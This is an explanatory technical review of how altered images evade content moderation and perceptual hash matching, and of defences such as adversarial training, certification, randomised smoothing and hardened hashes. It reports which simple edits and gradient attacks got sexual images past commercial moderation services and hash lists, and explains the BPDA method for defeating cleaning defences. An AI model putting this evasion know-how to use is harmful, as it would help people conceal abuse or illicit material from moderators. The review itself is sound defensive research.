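There may be no confirmed case of someone being framed with a forged match, but researchers have found thousands of altered images that people posted to get past moderation. All were advertisements that used sexual pictures. Outside researchers cannot obtain child abuse material, so evidence on other kinds of concealment comes from tests with adult pornography, violent images and ordinary photographs.

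### Altered advertisements on social networks

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined 4,042,698 images collected in 2018 from two Chinese platforms that ban sexual images, the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. It found 4,353 sexual pictures that advertisers had altered to evade automatic detectors, about one image in 930. Most promoted sexual products, some advertised gambling or drugs, and a few advertised child abuse material.

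To find them, the researchers built a detector that looks for contact details, such as a web address or QR code, and then examines each person in the picture separately. On 500 images that people had labelled, it flagged 233, of which 212 were altered advertisements, and missed 38 others, so the total of 4,353 is approximate.

The study counted a picture only if at least one of four widely used detectors missed it. Each detector caught between 28.5 and 39.7 per cent of these pictures, and 35.6 per cent got past all four. These rates make the detectors look worse than they were, because the count leaves out every altered picture that all four caught. The platforms had probably also removed some pictures before the researchers could collect them. The study shows that altered pictures reach the public, but its data can't be used to work out what share of attempts succeed.

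The detectors tended to fail on the same pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, only about 19 per cent of the pictures would have passed all four. A second detector is therefore likely to catch fewer of the pictures the first one misses than an operator would expect from multiplying the miss rates.

Advertisers also often reused their material. Of the 4,353 pictures, 3,981 shared sexual content with at least one other, and the largest campaign included 1,238 versions of a single picture. A detector that handles that picture badly will miss many advertisements. But reuse also helps defenders, because the contact details customers need are harder to disguise than the picture. One QR code appeared in 669 different pictures.

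### Visible changes and real offenders

Anyone could see that these pictures had been altered. Yuan and colleagues also searched their collection for the kind of example studied in laboratories, a clean-looking picture with barely visible changes that fools every detector, and found none. To test whether their own detector would have caught such pictures, they made 200 with a gradient attack on one of the four commercial and open-source detectors. That detector missed all 200, while theirs caught 196. Their search might still have missed pictures with faint changes designed to fool their own detector.

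Advertisers have no reason to hide their changes to an image, and neither do pirates who film a boxing match from a television screen. People who share abuse material can also make visible edits, though they risk prosecution if a detector flags the material. Defenders should therefore worry first about offenders who make obvious edits without knowing anything about the detector.

Evidence from other areas of security is similar. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about programs that detect intruders on computer networks, and describes the most practical attacks as simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.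 But faint changes are hard to notice, so some gradient-based attacks may have gone unrecorded. Offenders could also turn to computed changes if detectors became able to handle the obvious ones.

The field study covers two platforms in one country. In a smaller check of 80,000 images from popular posts on Twitter, Yuan's group found six altered advertisements, a rate about 14 times lower than in the field study. They think strict enforcement in China gives advertisers more reason to alter their pictures. If so, the new British rules could lead to more evasion as well as more detection.

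The researchers identified 377 accounts that advertisers had taken over from ordinary users to post these pictures. They could examine only accounts that still existed, and Baidu had already banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts involved on its forum. A platform that bans every account behind a flagged picture will also punish some users whose accounts were hijacked.

### Five detectors and fifty pictures

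Field studies cannot measure how often altered pictures fail to pass moderation, so researchers have also tested detectors directly. In *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images* (2023), Bethany, Seong and colleagues submitted 50 sexually explicit pictures to five detectors, from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. They then used a substitute model to alter the pictures in three ways and submitted them again. Four of the researchers checked the altered pictures and agreed that all were still recognisably explicit.

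The detectors caught an average of 88 per cent of the original pictures. In the three tests with altered pictures, the average fell to between 44 and 68 per cent. The lowest result for any detector was 4 per cent, while one detector never caught fewer than 76 per cent.

In their introduction, Bethany and colleagues claim that over 60 per cent of the altered pictures "were able to fully evade detection", but their own results contradict this. Even in the test where the detectors did worst, they missed an average of 56 per cent, including pictures they would have missed without any alteration. If "fully" means that a picture got past all five detectors, the figure can be at most 24 per cent, because the best detector in every test caught at least 76 per cent.

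With only 50 pictures, each one changes a rate by two percentage points, so small differences between the detectors mean little. The largest drops are far too big to be chance. They also confirm that changes prepared on a general-purpose image network can transfer to real moderation products whose design the attacker does not know.

Bethany's group also built a system that tries to remove such changes before classifying a picture. It recognised 84 to 89 per cent of altered sexual pictures, compared with 0 to 64 per cent for an ordinary network. The group tested it on some attacks it had not trained on, but claims only that it suits known attacks and acknowledges that it may be vulnerable to others.

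### Three moderation services in 2026

The largest audit so far, *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), tested the simpler kind of change that real advertisers use. It used about 600,000 queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, with seven kinds of ordinary edit that required no substitute model and no information about the services.

The researchers first submitted the original pictures to each service and kept those it flagged as unsafe. They then measured the share of these that the same service passed after the edit. Because this compares each service's decision with its own earlier one, the result does not depend on whether a picture really breaks the rules.

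All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic pictures. One edit, applied in the same way to every picture, reversed 62 of 985 unsafe verdicts at one service (6.29 per cent), 74 of 912 at another (8.11 per cent) and 423 of 962 at the third (43.97 per cent). These rates exclude the pictures that each service had missed before the edit. If those also passed after the edit, the services would have missed 7.7, 16.2 and 46.1 per cent of the 1,000 pictures.

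Part of the difference may come from how the researchers interpreted the services' outputs. Only OpenAI's service returns a plain yes or no. For the other two, the researchers had to decide which labels or likelihoods counted as unsafe, and an operator who chose a different cut-off would get different rates.

An advertiser with many hijacked accounts can post 1,000 edited pictures and be satisfied if 63 get through, but someone uploading an illegal picture to the same service from his own account would face a 94 per cent chance of being flagged.

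### How much damage counts as success

An adjustable edit can fool any detector if it is strong enough to destroy the picture. Alecci and colleagues therefore limited these edits using multi-scale structural similarity, a measure that compares the patterns in two pictures at several levels of detail and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. For each picture, they used the strongest edit that kept its similarity to the original at or above a chosen limit.

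At a limit of 0.6, one adjustable edit reversed between 30 and 46 per cent of the unsafe verdicts, depending on the service. This limit still allows obvious damage to the image, which would be unacceptable in an attack meant to be invisible but is reasonable for concealment if viewers can still recognise the content. The limit did not apply to the fixed edit because its strength cannot be adjusted.

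The researchers also tested OpenAI's service with every edit strength they had prepared, without requiring the altered pictures to stay similar to the originals. Depending on the type of edit, between 86 and 100 per cent of the flagged pornographic pictures passed at one or more strengths. Some may have passed only after becoming unrecognisable, so these figures are of little use by themselves.

The fixed edit reversed 34.66 per cent of OpenAI's verdicts on a mixed collection of sexual, violent and self-harm images and 21.47 per cent on a collection of memes, compared with 8.11 per cent on the pornographic pictures. Within the mixed collection, self-harm images passed most often.

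These collections also contained more pictures that were borderline by the service's standards. Before any edit, the service flagged 91 per cent of the pornographic pictures but only 23 per cent of the mixed collection and 12 per cent of the memes. A small edit can push a picture that barely crosses the threshold back below it, which may partly explain the higher rates. The audit measured only changes from unsafe to safe. An operator who wants to correct the problem also needs to know how often the same edits make innocent pictures look unsafe, since a more sensitive detector could lead to more false accusations.

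Alecci's group conclude that building a moderation service on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, does not by itself make the service robust. The conclusion holds, because the edits also succeeded against OpenAI's moderation service, which OpenAI says is based on the foundation model GPT-4o. But Amazon and Google have not published enough to show what their systems are built on, so the audit cannot show whether foundation models resist such edits better or worse than older classifiers.

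A platform that buys one of these services has less reason to trust a "safe" verdict on an edited picture than on an original. It can measure the difference by making ordinary edits to pictures it has already judged and running them through the service. Alecci and colleagues recommend repeating such tests and using the service as only one layer of moderation.

### Two opposite findings on hash matching

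Hash matching misses some copies that nobody altered to evade it. Two studies reach opposite conclusions about how much deliberate evasion raises the miss rate.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested PDQ and four simpler hash functions, but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. They used ordinary photographs as stand-ins for listed illegal images and altered each one until its hash no longer matched the original's. They made 10,000 attempts per function, at three matching thresholds. All succeeded except for one photograph under one function, so they report a success rate of more than 99.9 per cent.

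Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash and reported "notable robustness" in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). They argue that earlier studies overlooked three limits on a real attacker: how much he can distort the picture, how many hashes he can compute, and how far the new hash must be from the old one.

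PDQ is the only function in both studies, so results for it are the best way to compare them. Both studies measured distortion as the typical change per pixel, where 0.1 is a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 grey levels.

| Condition or result for PDQ | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 in each of ten runs | 100 |
| Hashes the attacker could compute per photograph | Up to 8 million | Up to 5,000 |
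| Bits that had to change, out of 256 | More than 70, 85 or 90 | At least 77 |
| Success with distortion of up to 0.1 | 73.4%, at the 90-bit threshold | 0 to 1% |
| Success with any distortion | 100% | Not counted |

The biggest difference that could explain the disagreement is the number of hashes, as the earlier study used up to 1,600 times as many. The two groups also used different search methods, which may account for some of the gap. Neither the distortion limit nor the required difference between the hashes explains it, because Jain's group still succeeded on 73.4 per cent of the photographs with the same distortion limit and a hash threshold stricter for the attacker than the one Madden's group used.

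Whether 5,000 hashes is a realistic limit depends on where the matching happens. Someone with a copy of the hash function, as under client-side scanning or with the open-source PDQ, can compute as many hashes as they like. Madden and colleagues explain that slow software restricted how many pictures and hashes they could process, so their limit reflects their own tools more than any obstacle an offender would face.

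The limit is too generous for a server that keeps its hash function secret, because an outsider sees no hashes. Jain and colleagues' result does not apply to such a server, since their attacker could read every hash. The attacker also knew the threshold, though they argue that he could estimate it, and the attack worked even at very loose thresholds.

Madden and colleagues' results also undermine their general conclusion. Within the limit of 5,000 hashes, one of their attacks hid 92 per cent of the photographs from PhotoDNA, and another hid 28 per cent from NeuralHash. Only PDQ resisted all their attacks. The PhotoDNA figure is hard to apply to a real platform, because they compared hashes by counting differing bits, while PhotoDNA hashes are usually compared using the L2 norm. But the figure cannot support a claim that PhotoDNA is robust. Prokos's group had already reported a similar rate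 with more hashes and more distortion.

One proposed defence flips a tenth of the hash's bits at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change to the image helped. This lowered the attack's highest success rate from 92 to 27 per cent for PhotoDNA and from 28 to 2 per cent for NeuralHash. The flips also affect copies that nobody has tried to disguise, so a platform would have to accept more missed copies or loosen its matching threshold.

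### The price of a looser threshold

Jain and colleagues estimated how many false alarms each threshold would cause on WhatsApp if images were checked against a list of 100,000 illegal ones. WhatsApp users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. The table gives the estimates for PDQ and the shares calculated from them.

| Differing bits still accepted as a match | False alarms per day | Share of all images |
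|---|---|---|
| 70 | About 1 million | 0.02% |
| 85 | About 130 million | 2.9% |
| 90 | About 1.6 billion | 36% |

Raising the matching threshold from 70 to 90 bits multiplies false alarms by about 1,600, yet all the attacks on PDQ still succeeded at 90. Estimates across the five hash functions ranged from about 1 million to 3.3 billion false alarms a day. In an encrypted service, each false alarm could expose a private picture to a reviewer.

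Longer lists make the problem worse. With 500,000 entries, PDQ's false alarm rate at 70 bits rose to 0.11 per cent, or about 5 million images a day. At 90 bits, only 23.4 per cent of the altered photographs escaped the longer list, but those it caught were mostly matching unrelated entries, just as innocent pictures do.

Hash matching can produce fewer false alarms than even the lowest of these estimates. After reviewers noticed duplicates in the photograph collection, Jain's group removed 8,526 of them and repeated the work. The false alarm rate at the strictest threshold in their original paper was then zero or close to it, and they dropped that threshold from the revised version as unreasonable. A platform could use such a threshold to keep false alarms very low, but an offender would then need to alter an image even less to avoid a match.

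Apple planned to flag an account only after several matches, which protects innocent users from accidental matches but cannot identify offenders whose altered pictures no longer match. Jain and colleagues compared innocent users who each share 1,000 pictures with offenders whose 1,000 include 100 altered illegal ones. Both groups were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because the altered pictures matched the list about as rarely as innocent ones did.

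A platform can add any altered picture it finds to its list. To test how well this works, the researchers made 50 altered versions of each of 100 photographs. The versions' hashes differed from one another by about the matching threshold, so listing one version would often fail to catch another. It would still catch reposts of the same version, which can be common. One altered advertisement in Yuan and colleagues' collection appeared 4,171 times, posted by 251 users.

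## Training and certifying models to withstand small changes

Adding altered copies to a hash list helps only after somebody has found them. An operator can also change the classifier or hash function so that small changes to a picture no longer affect the result. Adversarial training does this by training the model on attacked pictures. Certification proves, for a given picture, that no change below a certain size can alter the result.

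### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce within the budget, instead of on the original picture as in ordinary training. This is the defender's half of the min-max problem that Mądry's group posed. Nobody can find the true worst version for a large network, so the training program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of pictures, it runs PGD against the current parameters, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. It repeats the attack for each batch because the parameters have changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

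A ten-step PGD attack computes ten extra gradients for every picture in every round of training. In *CERTPHASH*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the total training time for small networks that compute perceptual hashes. On photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, ordinary training took about 70 minutes and adversarial training six and a half hours, mostly because adversarial training went through the pictures 160 times instead of 40. For a network with 100 million parameters, a single pass took nearly five times as long.

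Adversarial training also makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. The invented example with a visible and a faint property shows why. A classifier that uses both properties is right on 99.6 per cent of ordinary pictures, but on only 3 per cent after an attacker reverses the faint one. A classifier that ignores the faint property is right 84 per cent of the time, with or without the attack. Adversarial training pushes a network towards ignoring the faint property, which is useful evidence when nobody has tampered with it.

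### Robust accuracy since 2017

RobustBench, a public ranking started by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues in 2020, tests defended networks with AutoAttack. It also accepts results from stronger attacks designed against a particular network, so a network's "best known" robust accuracy can fall after publication. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, in per cent.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
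|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | – | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Best without extra training data | 2020 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Best with extra training data | 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60 | 73.10 |

Mądry's network made about two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the undefended one. Bartoldson's made only slightly more than the undefended one, but it is much larger and was trained on far more data, so it would be fairer to compare it with an undefended network of similar size trained on the same data. An attacker who alters pictures by no more than the permitted amount can still change the answer of Bartoldson's network on 21 per cent of the pictures it classifies correctly, compared with 49 per cent for Mądry's.

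The network that led the ranking in April 2026 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson and colleagues. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. According to RobustBench, the team trained the network on 300 million additional synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of training photographs in CIFAR-10 (50,000). The best robust accuracy rose by 22 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, but by only eight between 2020 and 2024.

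A team building a detector of abuse material could hardly use this approach, because generating synthetic abuse images is a crime in many countries. It could start from a robust network trained on legal images, but would then have to measure how much of the robustness remained after retraining.

*MeanSparse* (2024) proposes a way to improve robustness without new adversarial training. It adds a step to a finished network that removes small variations in the network's internal values around their average. Applied to Bartoldson's network, this appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, but a stronger attack, which replaced the added step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, cut the figure to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the original network's. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, RobustBench lists a similar fall from 44.78 to 42.25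 per cent, compared with 42.66 for the network without the extra step.

Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet, even though RobustBench allows changes of only 4/255 there. In June 2024, *MeanSparse* reported raising the record from 59.56 to 59.64 per cent. Given the two corrections on the smaller datasets, a gain that small is not evidence that the method helps.

All these figures apply only to the kind of change used in the ranking. A network trained against L-infinity changes can still fail against L2 changes, as Mądry's MNIST network did under Square Attack. Results at 8/255 are also weak evidence of how well a network handles the crops, blurs and overlaid text that advertisers used to get pictures past moderation.

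### Proving that no small change can succeed

An attack may fail only because it was too weak. A certificate removes this doubt by calculating limits on what the network can output for every picture within the budget.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with a range. Take the toy detector with the score g = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and the picture (0.50, 0.30), which scores 0.10. With a budget of 0.01, x₁ lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and x₂ between 0.29 and 0.31. The lowest possible score is

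2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.31 = 0.05

which is still above zero, so no permitted change can alter the decision. With a budget of 0.03 the lowest score is −0.05, and the certificate fails, as it should, because an attack of that size succeeded in the first section.

The program passes such ranges through the network layer by layer. Yang and colleagues give the example of an input between −1 and 2 and three layers with weights of 2, 3 and 4. After each of the first two layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer gives a range from −2 to 4, which becomes 0 to 4. The second gives 0 to 12, and the third 0 to 48.

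These ranges always contain the true values but are often much too wide. Suppose two units both copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a program that treats the two ranges separately gets −1 to 1. Such errors build up over many layers. Linear bound propagation reduces them by keeping a formula for each unit's upper and lower limit instead of a plain range, but it takes more computation.

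Certification can therefore fail even when a picture is safe. The true robust accuracy lies between the lower limit given by certificates and the upper limit given by attacks. Yang's group could certify only 0.01 per cent of pictures at 8/255 for an adversarially trained hash network, yet 31 per cent withstood an attack that used slightly larger changes. Certified training narrows this gap by minimising the calculated worst case instead of the loss on the changes PGD finds. In the group's experiments, it took about 8 per cent less time than adversarial training.

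### Voting over noisy copies

Bound propagation becomes too loose or too slow for many large networks. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

Suppose that the most common answer has a probability of at least pA under this noise, and that no other answer has a probability above pB. The vote then stays the same for every change to the picture with an L2 norm below

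R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof rests on how much two overlapping clouds of noise can differ. When an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, he moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, set out the argument for a decision with two answers. The share of copies that give the winning answer cannot fall below

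Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ )

In the example, the original answer keeps at least 75 per cent of the votes after a change of size 0.3. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50 per cent, so the certificate does not cover larger changes.

More noise can give a larger radius, but only if the classifier still recognises what is in the noisy copies. A σ of 0.5 is about 128 grey levels, half the full range of brightness. The method also takes more computation, because the operator can estimate pA only by classifying a sample of noisy copies, usually thousands. The guarantee then holds with a stated level of confidence.

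### What a certificate leaves out

An L2 norm adds up changes over the whole picture, so a radius of 0.64, with pixel values that run from 0 to 1, allows only a small change to each value if the change is spread evenly. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, it allows about three grey levels per value. For a typical ImageNet picture, which has 150,528, it allows 0.4 of a grey level, less than the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If an attacker changes every value in the ImageNet picture by one level, the system may still withstand the attack, but the guarantee no longer proves that it will.

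The certificate also covers only small changes to pixel values. Cropping a picture slightly or rotating it by two degrees leaves the scene looking nearly the same, but it changes many pixels by large amounts and so usually falls far outside the certified radius. Because someone concealing an illicit picture can choose how to crop it, a guarantee against small changes is more useful against framing, where the attacker needs a picture that looks ordinary to its recipient.

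A certificate guarantees that small changes to an image won't change the classifier's answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. If a detector wrongly flags a family photograph, the certificate can cover that mistake too. Even a detector that flags every image would have a perfect certificate against concealment.

### Certified perceptual hashes

Perceptual hashes are harder to certify than classifiers because the defender has two conflicting goals. Altered copies of a picture should keep nearly the same hash, while different pictures should have different hashes even after an attacker alters one.

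Yang and colleagues addressed both in CertPHash, a neural network trained to reproduce the hashes of PhotoDNA or PDQ. They minimise

L = L_evasion + λ · L_collision + μ · L_functionality

The first term uses an upper bound on how far any permitted change could move a picture's hash from the hash it should have. The second uses a lower bound on the distance between the hashes of two different pictures and adds a penalty when that distance falls below the matching threshold. The third keeps the calculated ranges narrow early in training and is then phased out. The researchers also trained on rotated, cropped, recoloured and compressed pictures.

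The researchers' version based on PhotoDNA was certified to keep a matching hash under any change of up to 8/255 for all 10,000 COCO test pictures. With ordinary training, no pictures were certified at that limit. To check the result, the researchers attacked the networks with changes of at most about nine grey levels. One per cent of pictures escaped the certified network, compared with 69 per cent for the network given adversarial training and 89 per cent for the one given ordinary training.

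Yang's group report 100 per cent certified protection against evasion and 95 per cent against collisions, but the two figures come from different networks. The collision figure comes from a smaller network, using handwritten digits and hashes based on PDQ, because the verification method could not handle the larger one. That figure also covers only pictures within 96 grey levels of each digit at every pixel. An attacker who wants to frame someone would probably start from an unrelated picture that differs by more than that.

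For photographs, the evidence on collisions comes from attacks, not proofs. When Yang's group tried to force matches between COCO pictures, they succeeded on 90 per cent with ordinary training, 22 per cent with adversarial training and 19 per cent with certified training. Certified training was therefore hardly better than adversarial training at preventing forced matches.

In a test closer to moderation, Yang and colleagues altered 6,000 celebrity portraits to match the hashes of 6,000 sexual pictures. None matched at 8/255, 0.04 per cent matched at 16/255 and 21 per cent matched at 32/255. An attacker would therefore have to damage the pictures much more visibly. But the networks worked on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and the group had trained the one in this test on the same two kinds of pictures.

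### A hash that matches everything

*RD-PHash* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a serious problem with the PDQ version of CertPHash, which is that its bits divide pictures unevenly. The paper measured the entropy of each bit over 1,000 COCO photographs. A bit that is 1 for half of the pictures has an entropy of 1, and a bit that never changes has an entropy of 0. PDQ's bits averaged 1.00, while CertPHash's averaged 0.50 or 0.43, depending on the training budget.

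If all bits behave alike, an entropy of 0.50 means that each bit takes its less common value for only 11 per cent of pictures. Two unrelated pictures would then differ in about 20 per cent of the 256 bits, or roughly 50. Yang's group counted two PDQ hashes as matching if they differed in at most 90 bits, so a typical pair of unrelated pictures would match.

Sun and colleagues confirmed this. With a threshold of 20 per cent of the bits, the PDQ version matched all 2,000 unrelated pairs they tried, and the PhotoDNA version matched 5.9 per cent. Even the lower rate would make matching against a long list useless. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches, but the operator would have to recalculate the guarantees because every certificate depends on the threshold.

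The two critical studies share several authors, so they are not independent. Both tested photographs, but Yang's group had published results for the PDQ version only on handwritten digits, so that version may not have been trained on similar images. In Sun's tests, it matched every copy altered by a black-box attack or a mild ordinary edit. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a hash that matches unrelated pictures is likely to match altered copies too. White-box attacks still evaded it 94.7 per cent of the time.

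Yang's group reported good results on a different measure, AUC, which averaged 0.98 for CertPHash and 0.92 for PDQ across 16 kinds of ordinary edit. AUC measures whether true copies have closer hashes than unrelated pictures do. It does not depend on the operator's threshold, so a hash can score well even if every pair falls below that threshold.

Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) had met the same failure in an extreme form while training DINOHash, which was designed to recognise known AI-generated pictures and is described in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*. They first trained the network to give a picture and its attacked version the same hash. The network met that goal perfectly by giving every picture the same hash. They then required the attacked version to keep the hash that the original network, before any training against attacks, had given the clean picture, and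 the collapse stopped.

DINOHash shortens the output of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, to 96 bits. Its developers report a performance of 62.0 per cent under attack at 4/255 and 64.8 per cent at 8/255, compared with at most 0.1 per cent for NeuralHash. Performance should not improve when the attacker is allowed larger changes, since every smaller change is still available. The attack at 8/255 must therefore have missed some of the worst changes, unless the difference is chance. In later tests by Sun's group, a white-box attack evaded DINOHash on every picture, using changes that averaged about 11 grey levels or more. Adversarial training may have made evasion harder, but it did not make it "extremely difficult", contrary to what Singhi and colleagues claim.

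### Giving every bit a similar margin

Jiang and colleagues propose a fix for PDQ that requires no training. PDQ describes a picture as a mixture of smooth waves, and writes a 1 for each wave whose strength is above the median and a 0 for the rest. All but a few of the waves are weak, with strengths close to the median, so an attacker can flip their bits with very small changes to the picture.

RD-PHash mixes the wave strengths before applying the threshold. It multiplies the list of strengths z by a fixed matrix R, chosen at random from those that preserve the list's overall length:

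z' = R · z, with RᵀR = I

Averaged over such matrices, the square of each of the m new values is ‖z‖²/m. Suppose the strengths are 9, 1, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 84, so each new value has an average square of 21 and a typical size of about 4.6. The three weak values have become much stronger, and the strong one has become weaker.

In tests on 400 pictures, this reduced the number of bits that attackers flipped by up to 71 per cent, even when the attackers knew the matrix. The bits remained almost perfectly balanced, and the hash was also more robust to cropping and rotation than PDQ. But Jiang's group counted flipped bits rather than missed pictures, so an operator cannot work out an evasion rate from the results. The group tested only attacks that push a hash away from its original value, not attacks that push it towards a chosen one, and has no robustness certificate yet.

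### Protecting pictures already in circulation

DualShield, by Sun and colleagues, combines two methods and works with existing hash functions that use neural networks. In randomised smoothing, the system adds noise to both an uploaded picture and the listed picture, compares their hashes, repeats this 100 times and takes a majority vote. Hardening slightly alters the listed picture before anyone publishes it, so that later copies match it more securely.

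Hardening is useful to a photographer or news agency that controls when a picture first appears. It cannot protect a list of illegal images, because offenders already have the unaltered originals and would make their copies from those. Only the results for smoothing without hardening therefore apply to abuse material.

| Defence, averaged over eight hash functions | White-box evasion (%) | Black-box evasion (%) | Certified L2 radius |
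|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 20.6 | – |
| Smoothing | 43.8 | 18.0 | 0.252 |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8 | 1.3 | 0.299 |

Smoothing alone more than halved the success of white-box attacks but hardly affected black-box ones. Even the 43.8 per cent figure may be too optimistic, because Sun's group seem to have computed their attacks on the ordinary hash and then tested the finished pictures on the smoothed one. An attacker who averaged over the noise during the search, as physical attacks average over camera angles, would probably do better.

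Results also differed widely between the hash functions behind these averages. For NeuralHash, smoothing alone gave a certified radius of 0.17, and only 51 per cent of pairs had a guarantee at 0.2. The two CertPHash versions reached 0.299 without hardening, the highest value the test could produce. For each certificate, the researchers tested 5,000 noisy pairs, using noise with σ = 0.1. Even if all 5,000 match, they can be 99.9 per cent confident only that the true share of matches is at least 99.86 per cent, which gives a radius of 0.299. To reach 0.4 with the same noise, they would need about 218,000 pairs, all matching.

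For pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, a radius of 0.3 allows an average change of less than a tenth of a grey level per value. The smallest attack in the study was more than 100 times larger, changing values by about 11 grey levels on average. The certificate therefore has almost no bearing on the evasion rates in the table, which measure only how well the system withstood the attacks the researchers tried.

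Where hardening is possible, it has drawbacks. Some hardened pictures showed visible changes in texture. After ordinary edits such as crops and rotations, the hash function SSCD missed 0.5 per cent of copies without the defence and 23.6 per cent with the full defence.

| Method | Alters the picture before publication? | Proven guarantee | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertPHash | No | Evasion up to 8/255 on small photographs; collisions only on digits | Many false matches in later tests |
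| DINOHash | No | None | A later white-box attack always succeeded |
| RD-PHash | No | None | No tests of forced matches |
| DualShield, smoothing only | No | Evasion up to an average L2 radius of 0.252 | Many comparisons for each upload |
| DualShield, full version | Yes | Evasion up to an average L2 radius of 0.299 | Unusable for pictures already in circulation |

The methods that leave pictures unaltered would still require new hash lists from the organisations that hold the illegal pictures. CertPHash, DINOHash and RD-PHash produce different hashes from the functions now in use. Smoothing keeps the existing hash function but needs hashes of noisy copies of each picture, which a platform that has only the original hashes cannot make. The organisations would have to supply them, and at 100 per picture, a list of one million entries would grow to 100 million.

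## Cleaning or detecting altered images, and why many such defences failed

Training a classifier to resist attacks takes a lot of computation and reduces its accuracy somewhat, so many researchers have left the classifier unchanged and added a safeguard in front of it. The safeguard may transform every picture to destroy the perturbation, rebuild the picture with a generative model, or reject pictures that look altered. Many of these defences did well in their developers' tests but failed when specialists re-examined them.

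### Transform, restore or reject

An input transformation slightly changes every picture before the classifier processes it, for example by compressing, blurring or randomly resizing it, or by adding random noise. These changes usually preserve the content of a photograph but may destroy a faint perturbation. Compression undid most of the query attacks that Panebianco's group tested, though those attacks were not designed to withstand it.

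Purification goes further and replaces the picture with a reconstruction. Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a program that learns to remove noise from pictures step by step and is also behind many image generators. The purifier first adds enough noise to mask the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result. More noise masks stronger perturbations but also destroys more of the picture. *ADBM* (2024) reports tests in which adding more noise steadily raised accuracy on attacked pictures and lowered it on unaltered ones.

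Purifiers seldom recover the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that they mostly weaken a perturbation by smoothing it and rarely reverse it.

A detector of adversarial examples judges whether someone has tampered with a picture, without changing it. It may be a second neural network trained on attacked pictures, or a statistical test. This looks easier than classification, because the detector does not have to work out what the picture showed before the attack.

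### Gradient masking

A defence can make gradient attacks fail even though images that would fool the classifier still exist. These attacks follow the slope of the loss, so a defence that flattens or scrambles the slope leaves them with no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, was an early case.

The toy detector from the first section shows how masking works. It labels a picture malicious when the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ is above zero, and the picture (0.50, 0.30) scores 0.10. Suppose the operator rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before scoring. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack leaves the picture unchanged. But if the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by 0.06, the picture rounds to (0.4,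 0.4), which scores −0.4 and is labelled innocent.

He can find this change by ignoring the rounding when he computes the gradient, which is then (2, −3) as before. For some pictures, the rounding even helps him. Without rounding, the picture (0.56, 0.34) also scores 0.10, and he would have to change each pixel by 0.02 to flip the decision. With rounding, a change of 0.011 is enough.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this trick into a general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If p is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the attacker runs each picture x̂ through the real defence but estimates the gradient as

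∇ₓ f(p(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = p(x̂)

This works when the cleaning step changes the picture only a little. If the step changes the picture more, the attacker can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of it. The stronger attack that erased MeanSparse's apparent gain used the same idea.

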